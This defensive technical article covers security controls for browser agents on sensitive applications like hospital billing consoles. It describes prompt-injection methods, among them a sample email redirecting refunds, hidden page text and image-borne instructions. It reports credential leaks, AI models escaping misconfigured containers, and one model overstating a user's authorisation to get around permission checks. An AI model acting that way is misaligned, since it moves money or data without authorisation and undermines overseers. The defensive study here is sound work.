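# Browser Isolation, Zero-Trust Access and Forensic Session Recording for AI Agents on Sensitive Applications

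## Agents in the browser and the three controls

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating. Organisations now use these agents on sensitive applications, which are web applications where a wrong read or write causes serious harm. Examples include payment consoles and patient record systems. Organisations can apply three security controls to this work. Remote browser isolation runs the browser on a separate machine and sends only a rendering of the page to whoever is using it. Zero trust is an approach in which no request is trusted because of its network location, so a gateway has to authorise each one based on identity and context. Session recording stores what the browser displayed, received and sent, and the commands it carried out.

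All three controls are older than browser agents. US nuclear weapons laboratories were giving staff disposable virtual desktops by 2009, so that closing the session also removed any malware the browser had picked up. Zero trust spread as staff and applications moved out of the office network, and firms recorded sessions largely to audit administrators and contractors. The designers had in mind a human user who looks at the rendered page and never reads the code beneath it, whereas an agent may well read that code and may act on what it finds.

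### How a browser agent works

The agent runs in a loop. Software around the model captures the current page and passes it to the model with the user's task. The model returns an action, the software performs it in the browser, and the loop starts again with a fresh capture.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents whose models receive screenshots, structured text or both. A screenshot preserves the layout, but the model has to work out where a button is. Structured text gives the model labels and identifiers instead of pixels. It comes from the DOM (the document object model, the browser's internal tree of everything on a page) or from the accessibility tree, a reduced version that browsers build for screen readers. Structured text can also include things that are not on the screen. In an example from *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a screenshot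 agent has to scroll to a button below the visible part of the page, while a DOM agent may already have it in its list of page elements.

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 hospital administration tasks on a simulated patient record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. According to Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* leaderboard (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of the tasks using screenshots and 51.9% using the accessibility tree.

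The model outputs a short instruction, such as "click element 14" or a pair of coordinates. An automation library such as Playwright or Puppeteer turns it into browser commands. For Chromium browsers, these usually travel over the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), an interface for controlling and observing the browser. Chrome's documentation divides the protocol into domains such as DOM and Network. Each domain has commands that software can send and events that the browser emits, all in JSON, a plain-text data format. The Page.captureScreenshot command produces the image that the model receives. The Input domain sends actions to the browser, and Chromium's definition of it describes a touch by its x and y position in the visible page.

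So the command that approves a refund may contain two numbers and no mention of money. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) calls this the semantic gap. The same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer, so a rule about clicks is close to useless. The meaning appears one step later, when the browser turns the click into an HTTP request with a method, an address and parameters. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for instance, a POST request to the address for SSH keys means that someone is adding a login key to the account. But the request can also be incomplete. *CELLMATE* reports that the total of an Amazon shopping cart sometimes appears only in the DOM, so a checker that reads only requests would miss it.

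There is also a delay. The model may take seconds to choose an action, and the page keeps changing meanwhile. Jiang and colleagues define the resulting fault exactly. Let *s_c* be the state of the page when the software captures it and *s_u* the state when the action lands, and let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The fault occurs when

*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

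In a billing queue, a new claim could arrive at the top and push every row down, so that an agent's click meant for one patient's refund lands on another's. This weakness was widespread in a test of ten open-source agents. Such errors can happen without an attacker, although a hostile page can time its changes to cause them.

### What a logged-in session hands over

When a person signs in to a web application, the application gives the browser a cookie, and the browser attaches that cookie to every later request. The application treats any request with the cookie as coming from that person. An agent in the same browser has the same access, whatever its task. If a billing clerk asks an agent to check one refund, and the clerk's account can also export patient ledgers and write off debts, the agent's session can do those things too. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning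 that the authority comes with the session rather than the particular request.

Web applications rarely separate the agent from its user because they mostly assign permissions to accounts, and here both use the same account. The usual web defences don't help either. Applications guard against forged requests by checking that a request came from their own form, but as Hossen (2026) points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, the agent loads the genuine form and submits it. A separate account with fewer permissions would be better, and some applications could offer one. Meanwhile, common product features make the user's own logins easier for the agent to use. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) notes that real systems add persistent profiles, which keep logins alive between sessions, and automatic filling of credentials. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection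 attacks* (2025) advises users of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, to run the agent logged out where the task allows it, but work inside a billing console requires a login.

The session also weakens the barrier between websites. Browsers separate sites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port, and a script on one origin cannot read pages from another. An agent can carry data between origins because it reads a page on one and then types into another. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026. In four of them, text planted on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. Those products may have changed since.

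Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. In the original case, as Hossen retells it, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and also let callers name the output file. When a caller entered the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote the file, because nothing checked whether its authority was meant to be used on the target the caller chose. Similarly, a browser agent gets its authority from the session, and the page it is reading can supply the target.

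### One refund from start to finish

A hospital billing office might use an agent to issue refunds. Patients write to a mailbox that accepts email from anyone. The agent reads the mailbox, looks up each account in the billing console and refunds any overcharge shown in the payment record. The office has given it delegated authority, which is permission to act on the office's behalf within stated limits: up to $500 per refund, only to the card that made the payment, and only on accounts with an open request. Everything else goes to a clerk. The agent works through the browser because, as Bedi and colleagues observe, many hospital administration systems are old and have no programming interface.

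A patient asks for $180 back after paying twice for a scan.

1. A clerk starts the task. The hosting system creates a fresh browser on a disposable machine and signs it in to the mailbox and the billing console. Isolation sits here, around the browser.
2. The agent software captures the patient's email as a screenshot and a DOM extract and sends both to the model, which typically runs somewhere else. Page content therefore leaves the isolated machine at every turn of the loop, by design.
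3. The model replies with actions that open the patient's account. It finds the double payment and chooses the "Issue refund" button. CDP carries the click.
4. The browser turns the click into a POST request that names the account, the amount and the destination card, and attaches the session cookie.
5. The request reaches the access gateway, where the zero-trust check sits. A policy decision point compares the request with the agent's identity and limits, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it.
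6. The billing application checks the cookie, finds an account with permission to issue refunds, and records the payment. The confirmation page goes back to the browser, and from there to the model.

Session recording draws on three points along this path. The browser provides the screen and the CDP commands, and the gateway provides the request and the decision on it. The software that runs the loop provides the agent transcript, which is the stored sequence of the model's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

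### Five threats

The first threat is **a page that exploits the browser**. For example, an agent opens a link in a patient's email, and code on the page uses a browser flaw to run software on the machine. Engineers first built isolation to counter this threat, and AI may be making such attacks easier to mount. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a cyber evaluation on Firefox 147, in which Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

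**Threat 2: content that redirects the agent.** In this attack, usually called indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads to change what it does. The browser works correctly throughout. The attack is possible because the model receives its task and the page's text in the same stream, with no reliable marker of which words are instructions it should follow. In the refund case, the attacker needs only the mailbox's address, and could send an email saying that the hospital has moved to a new card processor and that refunds should go to the account below. Parker (2025) notes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the instructions can also appear in a user review or in a frame with another company's content, and calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to agentic browsers.

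How often the attack works depends heavily on the model and the test. Hossen gave agents tasks such as summarising a page about billing exports, and added a two-sentence note to the page, worded as an ordinary workflow instruction. In all 73 attack runs without a defence, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 either granted a third party access or registered an outside address for billing events, without the user's authorisation. When the note was harmless, they took no such action in any of 92 runs. The test site required no second confirmation, which made the attack easier than it would be on some real services.

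Newer models score far better on standard tests. Anthropic reports that when the security firm Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, attackers targeting Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the success rate against most models from other developers was between 24% and 53%. For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. These results are good, but they cover particular sets of attacks, and an attacker can make more than fifteen attempts through a mailbox open to the public at almost no cost. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

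**Threat 3: an agent that exceeds its task unprompted.** Without any attack, the agent does something it should not, by mistake or through excessive persistence. For example, it might refund a disputed charge because a refund button is available. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a similar failure in the hospital benchmark. An equipment order is invalid because the medical evaluation it depends on is more than six months old. Many agents can read the date but continue anyway, sometimes even trying to fax the incomplete paperwork.

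In the main test by Bedi and colleagues, the best agent finished 36.3% of tasks, while another got 82.8% of the individual steps right. Steel.dev records 51.9% for newer models by June 2026 in a different set-up, and notes that some agents exceeded 90% with prompts written for each task. The last figure suggests that many failures come from office rules that nobody had written down for the model. Persistence is a separate problem. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

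**Threat 4: stolen credentials.** A thief obtains a password, session cookie or one-time code and uses it without the agent. The agent itself can leak these credentials. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. Hossen cites an earlier case in which a comment on a public page led an agent to fetch a one-time password from its user's mailbox and post it in reply. An exposed CDP port gives an attacker nearly as much access as a password, since software that reaches it can list the open pages and attach to any of them.

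**The fifth threat is an operator or intruder who alters the records.** For example, a staff member might send a refund to a friend's card and delete that part of the recording, or an intruder might edit the transcript so that the agent appears to have made the decision. Such tampering removes the traces that the other four threats leave in the records, so access to the record store matters as much as access to the agent.

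### What each control promises

Isolation is meant to confine damage from the browser to a short-lived machine that holds little else, which addresses threat 1. It does not stop a refund the agent has been talked into, because that request leaves the isolated machine like any other. The access check is meant to ensure that each request fits the agent's identity and limits, whatever caused the request. It blocks a refund to a new card whether the agent was following an email, the model made a mistake or a thief sent the request, so it bears on threats 2, 3 and 4. Recording blocks nothing, but it is meant to let someone establish later what happened. Its value depends on how well it resists threat 5, which is why there is interest in tamper-evident logs, in which cryptographic checks reveal later changes or deletions. Some bad refunds will pass the first two controls. Suppose a patient who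 is owed nothing writes that a supervisor has already confirmed the overcharge, and the agent believes it. The gateway allows the refund because the amount is $180, the card is the one that paid and the request is open. The evidence that something went wrong is in the email and in how the model interpreted it.

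## How a remote browser session is displayed and controlled

Security companies first sold remote browsers for employees, who need a smooth picture that responds quickly to each key press. An agent looks at the page only once per turn, but it may receive much more than a picture, depending on how its operator connects it to the browser.

### From request to deletion

Sundberg, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Web Browser Remoting Across a Network Using Draw Commands*, a patent application from the network company Cloudflare, describe how a session starts and runs. With an employee as the user, it goes roughly as follows:

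1. The employee's browser asks for a page. A company proxy, a network gateway or a browser extension redirects the request to the isolation service.
2. The service starts a remote browser in a container, which is a walled-off compartment on a server.
3. The service sends the employee's browser a small page with a script and a key. The script uses them to contact the service, which brokers an encrypted connection between the employee's browser and the container.
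4. The service also sends code that will draw the page on the employee's screen and intercept keystrokes and mouse movements.
5. The remote browser downloads the website, applies its style sheets, runs its scripts and sends out a rendering. Clicks and keystrokes travel back, the remote browser acts on them, and the rendering changes.
6. The employee closes the session, and the service deletes the remote browser with its cookies and downloads.

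The service keeps the private key for its public web address outside the container, so a page that takes over the remote browser cannot steal the key. *Bandwidth throttling*, a patent from another vendor, Menlo Security, describes a similar layout, with a "surrogate browser" between the user's browser and the website.

Isolation services treat every remote browser as compromised and end it after each session, according to Remington in *Cloudflare + Remote Browser Isolation*, a 2020 post announcing that Cloudflare had bought an isolation start-up. Deleting the browser also removes its logins, so an agent has to sign in again each time, or its operator has to save the session cookies somewhere else, where they remain after the remote machine is deleted.

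Cloudflare's *Remote browser isolation* explains that the company decrypts users' web traffic to isolate it, so a hospital that sends patient records through the service is trusting Cloudflare with them.

### Streaming pixels

In pixel streaming, the server captures the remote browser's window as a series of images, compresses them and sends them to the user's device. The device only decodes and displays these images, so it never receives the page's HTML or runs any of the website's code.

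Without compression the stream would be enormous. A window of 1920 × 1080 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second, produces

1920 × 1080 × 24 × 30 = 1,492,992,000 bits per second,

or about 1.5 gigabits. To fit this into 5 megabits per second, the encoder has to shrink it about 300-fold. Video formats such as H.264 can do so partly because little changes between frames, especially on a billing console that sits still while a clerk reads. They also discard fine detail, which can blur small text.

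The server has to encode video continuously for each user, and the user doesn't see the effect of a click until the server has received it and sent back new frames. Remington calls the cost "financially prohibitive" for millions of users and reports many complaints about slowness. Remington had a reason to stress these problems because Cloudflare had just bought a competing method, but the arithmetic supports the point about bandwidth. Compatibility is good because the server can capture almost anything the remote browser can draw.

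Sundberg and colleagues warn that malicious code could still alter the pixels to send bad data to the receiving device. To do harm, that data would have to exploit a flaw in the software that decodes the images, which is a much smaller target than a whole browser.

### Rebuilding a cleaned page

In DOM reconstruction, the remote browser loads the website, and the service removes scripts and other content it classifies as dangerous. It then sends the remaining HTML, style sheets and fonts to the user's own browser, which rebuilds the page. This needs much less bandwidth than sending video, and text stays sharp because the local browser draws it. The local browser can also handle scrolling without contacting the server.

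The weakness is that website code still reaches the device. According to Cloudflare's *What is browser isolation?*, the cleaned page loads and executes again on the user's machine. The user is safe only if the service recognises every dangerous construct, including previously unseen ones.

Cleaning can also break the page. Remington reported in 2020 that some products struggled with Google's and Microsoft's office suites, and that a site could stop working after its publisher changed it. Sundberg and colleagues add that the method fails on some dynamic content, such as 3D graphics. A billing console that relies heavily on scripts could look normal even though its refund button does nothing.

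### Sending drawing commands

Cloudflare's own method, network vector rendering, intercepts the page at a later stage. Chromium draws everything in its window through a graphics library called Skia, using commands such as "fill this rectangle" or "put these letters here". The service captures these commands before Skia turns them into pixels, then compresses and encrypts them. A program on the user's device replays them with its own copy of Skia. The program is compiled to WebAssembly, a compact code format that ordinary browsers can run, so the user doesn't need to install anything.

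The website's HTML and scripts stay on the remote machine, and the code that runs locally comes from the vendor. Sundberg and colleagues' system sends photographs and video unchanged rather than as drawing commands, because lines and curves represent them badly. The device may therefore still have to decode media that the website supplied. Remington claims that the system is typically faster than local browsing and uses less bandwidth on most sites, but gives no measurements.

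Until 2026, the method did not cover the HTML canvas, a blank area that a page's script paints directly. Google Sheets and Microsoft's web-based Office draw much of their content on a canvas, so the server had to turn each one into pixels and send a large bitmap for every frame. Cloudflare's *Canvas Remoting*, updated in April 2026, describes how the service now captures the commands that paint the canvas and converts them into its own drawing instructions. The user's browser follows these instructions to draw on a hidden surface, then layers the result into the page.

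Cloudflare's *Canvas Remoting optimizes performance for productivity applications* claims that canvas remoting cuts bandwidth by 90% for Microsoft Word and other Office applications, from hundreds of kilobytes per second to tens, and runs Google Sheets at a steady 30 frames per second. Cloudflare, the vendor, does not describe the test behind these figures. Canvas remoting covers only two-dimensional canvases, so images from a medical viewer that draws with WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics, would still arrive as bitmaps.

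### Keyboard, clipboard and files

The user's actions and files travel to the remote browser, and an administrator can restrict them. Cloudflare's *Isolation policies* lists settings for copying, pasting, downloads, uploads, keyboard input and printing. All six allow everything by default, so switching on isolation alone restricts none of these actions.

An isolated session has two clipboards, one in the remote browser and one on the device. An administrator can let text pass between them, keep it within the remote clipboard, or forbid copying and pasting. If text must stay in the remote clipboard, a clerk can copy an account number from an isolated mailbox into an isolated billing console, but cannot paste it into a spreadsheet on the laptop. Downloads also have a middle option, which opens the file in the remote browser without saving it to the device.

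Each setting covers less than its name might suggest. Cloudflare notes that the mouse still works when the keyboard is disabled, and that a user can still type with a virtual keyboard on the page. In the refund case, an agent with no keyboard could still click "Issue refund" if the form already had the amount filled in. Blocking uploads does not stop a website from taking a file from a cloud storage service, or one that the remote browser has downloaded from another isolated site. The administrator needs a separate rule on web requests to catch those transfers.

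Administrators use these settings for two different purposes. One is to protect the user's device and passwords from a dangerous website. For example, Cloudflare suggests opening newly registered domains in a read-only mode that blocks typing, uploads and downloads. An employee can then look at a possible phishing page but cannot easily enter a password.

The other purpose is to protect a sensitive application from the device. A contractor's laptop may already have malware on it, so a hospital could require the contractor to use the billing console through a remote browser, with copying, printing and downloads blocked. Cloudflare describes this arrangement for contractors and others without a company device, and can also check whether requests contain confidential data. The contractor can see the patient ledger but cannot save it to the laptop, though malware that takes screenshots could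 still capture it.

The refund agent needs both kinds of protection at once because its public mailbox and billing console are open in the same remote browser. Isolation separates that browser from the device but does little to separate the two tabs. The device is now the machine that runs the agent's software, together with the model provider's servers.

### An agent in the user's seat

Clipboard rules do little against an agent, because it can read a patient's address on the page and type it elsewhere. How much of the page the agent receives matters more.

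An agent working on the employee's laptop receives whatever the isolation service sends there. If the service sends pixels, the agent gets only a picture of the page. If it sends drawing commands, the local DOM would probably contain the vendor's drawing program and few of the page's own elements, so the agent would again have to work from the picture. DOM reconstruction gives the agent a cleaned page to read, but the cleaning targets dangerous code. It would probably miss a hidden sentence telling the agent to change a refund's destination, because the sentence contains no code.

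Many agents connect to the remote browser directly over the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP). The website's code still runs on a separate machine, but the agent's software can retrieve whatever it requests, including the DOM, network responses and login cookies, rather than only a rendering of the page. AgentCore Browser is a hosted browser for agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Managing Browser Sessions* documents both CDP control through Playwright and a separate, narrower interface for mouse clicks, keyboard input and full-screen screenshots. An operator could restrict an agent to pixels by using the narrower interface and denying it the CDP connection. Telling the model to look only at screenshots would be a much weaker control, because its software could still fetch the rest.

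Displaying a page as pixels removes a large class of hidden text, because a screenshot omits text that the browser does not draw or draws underneath something else. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched real websites for planted instructions. Researchers loaded each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for it to finish drawing, found the text in the DOM and checked whether a person could see it. The hiding methods included elements that the page never displays, boxes of almost no size, clipping, tiny letters, poor contrast and other elements placed on top.

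The accessibility tree can also contain instructions that are not visible on the screen. In an Android test from *Not an A11y* (2026), an application showed harmless content on the screen and exposed a malicious instruction only through the tree. A web page can similarly hide instructions in labels meant for screen readers.

Other hidden text is harder to rule out. Pale grey letters on a white background are still in the screenshot, and whether the model can read them probably depends on the model and the image compression. The sample code in AWS's documentation also sets an option that lets the screenshot extend beyond the visible part of the page, so an instruction far down the page could reach the agent without being visible to a person watching the same browser.

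*Mind the Web* (2025) explains that visible instructions in comments, reviews and posts work against agents that read the DOM, screenshots or both. A fraudulent email to the refund mailbox can therefore state its instructions openly. Screenshots also expose an agent to words inside images, which a text-only agent would not receive. *MIRAGE* (2026) disguises its instructions in busy, dark parts of an image, where people are unlikely to notice them.

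There is little direct evidence on how much safer pixels are overall. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared an agent that read the accessibility tree with one that also received screenshots. Attacks succeeded in 8.7% of 104 runs with the tree alone and 10.5% of 105 runs with both, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of that size could miss a difference of several percentage points. More importantly, both agents had the tree, so the test did not measure the effect of removing it.

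### What a pixel-only agent gives up

The biggest drawback of screenshots is lower accuracy, but the pixels themselves account for only part of the gap between screenshots and the accessibility tree in the hospital benchmark. When Bedi and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on screenshots with Anthropic's computer-use tools instead of their general-purpose software, it finished 36.3% of tasks, up from 14.8%. Its success rate on form-filling steps rose from 23.4% to 88.9%. Better software therefore closed more than half of the gap without giving the agent more information about the page.

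The rest of the gap may also be smaller in practice. The benchmark's tree labelled each button with a stable identifier of the kind developers add for testing, and Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that real hospital portals rarely have such clean labels. *EntWorld* (2026) found a similar problem in older business applications, where accessibility information is often incomplete. The agents it tested still did worst with screenshots alone, better with the tree and best with both. The best agent completed 53.7% of tasks with both.

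Full HTML can help even more. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 330 office tasks in ServiceNow, a workplace platform, and varied the input the agents received. They did not test screenshots alone. The table shows success rates for three of the models tested and GPT-5.1's average input per step.

| | Accessibility tree | Tree and screenshot | Full HTML |
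|---|---|---|---|
| Input per step (tokens) | 6,720 | 7,446 | 56,653 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4% | no image input | 27.6% |

The two stronger models scored about 15 to 18 points higher with HTML than with the tree, but used more than eight times as much input. The smaller open model did worse with HTML and more often tried to click elements that did not exist. The HTML in this experiment included layout information, such as which element lies on top of another. Enomoto and colleagues think this helped the stronger models avoid clicking covered elements.

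The representation that helped strong models most also has the most room for hidden instructions. In principle, a model could use the layout information to recognise that a sentence is invisible and ignore it, but the experiment did not test that.

Pixel and text agents also fail in different ways. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking page with a privacy dialog in front of it. The screenshot agent recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong place. The tree agent did not detect that the dialog blocked the page and kept trying to use the elements behind it. According to *Probe to Act* (2026), text agents are efficient on clean pages but fail easily when the target is visual or missing from the text.

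Misplaced clicks can waste time and money. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) studied two agents on 39 desktop and browser tasks. In 23% of one agent's failures, the plan was right but the coordinates were wrong, and the agent kept repeating the step. It wasted 72 steps trying to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. One loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

Taking screenshots used less than 2% of task time for both agents, while model calls for planning and checking used more than three-quarters. Building the accessibility tree took 3 to 26 seconds, but that was for desktop applications, and a browser may be much faster. Martinho, Constant and colleagues report in *Introducing Kitesurf* that Chromium on Cloudflare's service took a median of 637 milliseconds for a screenshot and 472 milliseconds for HTML extraction. This is another vendor's measurement, but the 165-millisecond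 difference hardly matters when the model takes seconds to respond.

Bandwidth is also less of a problem for agents than for people. An agent that takes a screenshot every five seconds needs only one image in that time, while a video stream at 30 frames per second would send 150. So the main objections to pixel streaming, its cost and delay, largely disappear when the user is an agent.

Kitesurf is a browser that Cloudflare built for agents. It used 57.8 megabytes of memory to take a screenshot, compared with 271 for Chromium, but took longer. It starts each session fresh, and Martinho and colleagues advise against using it for logged-in sessions that must keep their state, which rules out most work in a billing console for now.

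Pixel-only agents are becoming more common for practical reasons. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark from November, uses only screenshots for its main results because every platform can supply them, whereas accessibility trees may be incomplete or missing. The models in the hospital and ServiceNow tests are no longer the newest, so the accuracy gap may have narrowed. A billing office could reasonably give the agent only screenshots of the public mailbox but allow it structured text in the billing console. This would keep hidden email text away from the model and give it more precise control where a misplaced click could move money. The model could still be misled by false statements in visible text, including any in notes written by patients, which the console may display.

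### Live view and takeover

AgentCore Browser gives the agent and a human supervisor separate connections to the same browser. AWS's *Resource and session management* describes the steps. The operator first defines a browser, including its network setting, permissions and any recording. A session then starts with a time limit. The agent's software connects to an automation address to navigate, click and take screenshots, while a person can watch and interact through a live-view address. The session ends when the operator stops it or it times out.

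AWS's *Session management*, written for the product's preview release, gives a default session limit of 15 minutes and a maximum of eight hours. The default could be tight, since one agent in the study by Abhyankar and colleagues took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs. If a session expires just after the agent submits a refund, the agent needs to check in the next session whether the refund went through before trying again. When a session ends, AWS terminates its small virtual machine and clears the machine's memory. The same page gives a 30-day retention period for session data, so deleting the machine does not necessarily delete everything from the session.

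Live view is a form of pixel streaming. AWS's *Live View* explains that each session starts its own server for DCV, Amazon's remote display software, which streams video of the browser and accepts input from the viewer. The viewer connects through a signed web address that expires. Because the connection also carries input, anyone who obtained the address before it expired could presumably operate the billing console, so the address needs to be protected like a password.

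Takeover is useful when a site requires information the agent should not see. For example, if the billing console requires a password and a one-time code, the hosting software disables the automation connection and prompts a clerk to take over. The clerk types both into live view, and the software then re-enables automation. The software should take a fresh capture of the page before the agent continues. The model does not see the password being entered, but it can then use the whole logged-in session. If the agent has CDP access, its software can also read the session cookie.

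A supervisor in live view may also see less than the agent does. If an agent that reads the page's DOM follows an invisible instruction and opens the wrong account, the supervisor sees the odd click but not the instruction behind it. An agent that works only from screenshots is easier to follow, because its screenshots can show roughly what the supervisor sees. The video shows a click only after it has happened, so to stop a wrong refund, the software has to pause before the agent presses the button and show the supervisor the account, amount and destination card.

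## The machine and network boundary around the browser

A supervisor watching the live view can catch a wrong click, but probably won't notice a page exploiting a browser flaw to take control of the browser. How far such an attack can spread depends on what separates the browser from the rest of the machine and which outside addresses the machine can reach.

### From browser process to virtual machine

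Operators have four main ways to separate a remote browser from its surroundings, and they often combine them.

Chromium's own sandbox runs web page code in renderer processes, which the operating system bars from opening files or using most devices directly. A renderer must request outside resources from a more privileged process, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the renderer and another to escape the sandbox. Some operators turn the sandbox off because it can conflict with a container's restrictions. The first flaw may then be enough to control everything in the container.

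A container gives a group of processes their own view of the machine's files, programs and network. These processes still request files, memory and other resources through system calls to the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. gVisor places a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. The substitute runs as an ordinary program, handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes a narrower set of calls to the host's kernel.

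A micro virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware. Amazon's Firecracker emulates only a few devices, which leaves less code for an attacker to probe.

| Layer | What neighbours still share | What a flaw there can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Browser process sandbox | The privileged browser process and the kernel | Other logged-in sites in the browser, and the machine's files |
| Container | The host's kernel | The host and every other container on it |
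| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind the substitute one | The same, but the attacker has to get through the substitute kernel first |
| Micro virtual machine | The host's virtualisation software and processor | The host and its other virtual machines |

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a now-patched flaw in runc, a program that starts containers. The flaw let a crafted container reach the host's files. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that advanced models can reliably escape containers with common misconfigurations when prompted to. Administrators can fix the simplest misconfigurations by running containers without special privileges or access to the container engine's control socket.

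An outer layer also limits the damage if an agent escapes its container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark behind AISI's finding. The benchmark puts each container inside a virtual machine, so a model that leaves the container has still not reached the host. The Stack reports that with a micro virtual machine, even an agent that controls the guest kernel has to break through the virtualisation software. That makes an escape much harder but not impossible.

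The software that checks the agent's traffic needs protection too. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and the checking software in another. The processor protects each machine's memory from the other and from the host, so an agent that takes over its own machine still cannot change the network rules or the log.

### What the separation costs

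*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. This delay is minor compared with a browser agent's slow model calls, and providers can hide it by keeping prepared machines waiting. gVisor does not boot a full virtual machine, but it slows system calls, which most affects work with many small file operations.

Memory is more likely to limit how many sessions fit on one host. Cloudflare measured 271 megabytes for a Chromium screenshot. At that rate, 100 browsers would need about 27 gigabytes, plus memory for the virtual machines' own kernels. Tracekit Box allows each machine 2 gibibytes by default.

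Airlock's second virtual machine adds further overhead. On a development board, file performance and the latency of small network messages worsened by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect little effect on typical agent tasks. That seems right for billing forms, but a live video view would use more of the remaining bandwidth.

These figures cannot be used to rank the designs because they come from different machines and workloads. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

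### Single-use sessions and what survives them

Deleting the remote browser after a session protects the next one only if the operator carries nothing over. NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* describes a virtual machine that keeps its files for days or weeks and contains a sandbox whose files reset between sessions.

A saved session cookie lets the agent return without logging in again, but anyone who stole the cookie during the first session can also use it until it expires or the billing console revokes it. Deleting the machine does not revoke the cookie, so the agent's software should also sign out of the console.

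A full browser profile also contains saved passwords, site permissions, extensions and data that websites have stored. If a hostile page gets the agent to install an extension, that extension will load in every later session that reuses the profile. Downloads can contain malware, or instructions that redirect the next agent that reads them. Even a harmless download can cause problems if one patient's statement is still in the folder when the agent starts on another patient's account.

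Long tasks create pressure to keep a machine's memory and files. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) describes SPACE, a sandbox from the AI search company Perplexity. SPACE runs each task in a Firecracker virtual machine, can save the machine's memory and files as often as every minute, and can keep them for up to a week. In one week it created more than 1.25 million sandboxes and handled 11.9 million reconnections, or more than nine for each new sandbox.

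Saving and restoring the browser's memory would help a refund agent that has to wait over a weekend for a clerk. But the saved memory of a logged-in browser probably contains cookies and patient data, and restoring it also restores any malware that was running. Perplexity lets customers use their own encryption keys, and new sandboxes cannot read the saved data after a customer revokes the key. For short refunds, it is safer to start a fresh browser each time and keep only the request number and result outside it.

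### Controlling outbound connections

A disposable machine can still send patient data to an attacker before the service deletes the machine. Egress control deals with this risk in four steps by limiting which outside addresses the machine may contact.

1. **Deny everything by default.** The browser's machine starts with no route to the internet except through a gateway. The alternative, a list of forbidden destinations, is likely to have gaps. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands for agents, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were open to bypass, depending on the type of bypass. Commands are easier to disguise than addresses, but anyone writing either kind of list has to anticipate every bad case.
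2. **Resolve names at the gateway.** The domain name system (DNS) turns a website's name into a numerical address. A lookup can itself carry data to an outside server, so the browser's machine should not make its own. The gateway looks up permitted names and rejects addresses inside the hospital's network. It also rejects the cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, in case a second lookup returns a different one.
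3. **Apply an allowlist.** The refund agent needs the mailbox, the billing console, their sign-in services and any servers that supply their scripts. Images that patients' emails load from other servers will not appear. This also closes a route for leaking data, because an image's web address can contain text from the page.
4. **Decrypt the traffic and check the real destination.** A browser normally names the site once when it opens an encrypted connection and again inside the encrypted request. Many unrelated sites also share addresses on content delivery networks, which serve websites from common machines. The gateway therefore decrypts the request, compares both names with the allowlist, checks that they belong with the address, and encrypts the request again. The browser has to trust the gateway's certificate, and the gateway can read any patient data that passes through.

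Palana, the platform for internal agents at the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, uses network rules to contain agents and a proxy to make and record decisions that depend on the application. Agents start with no access and are then allowed to reach only the internal services they need.

### Nine models against SPACE

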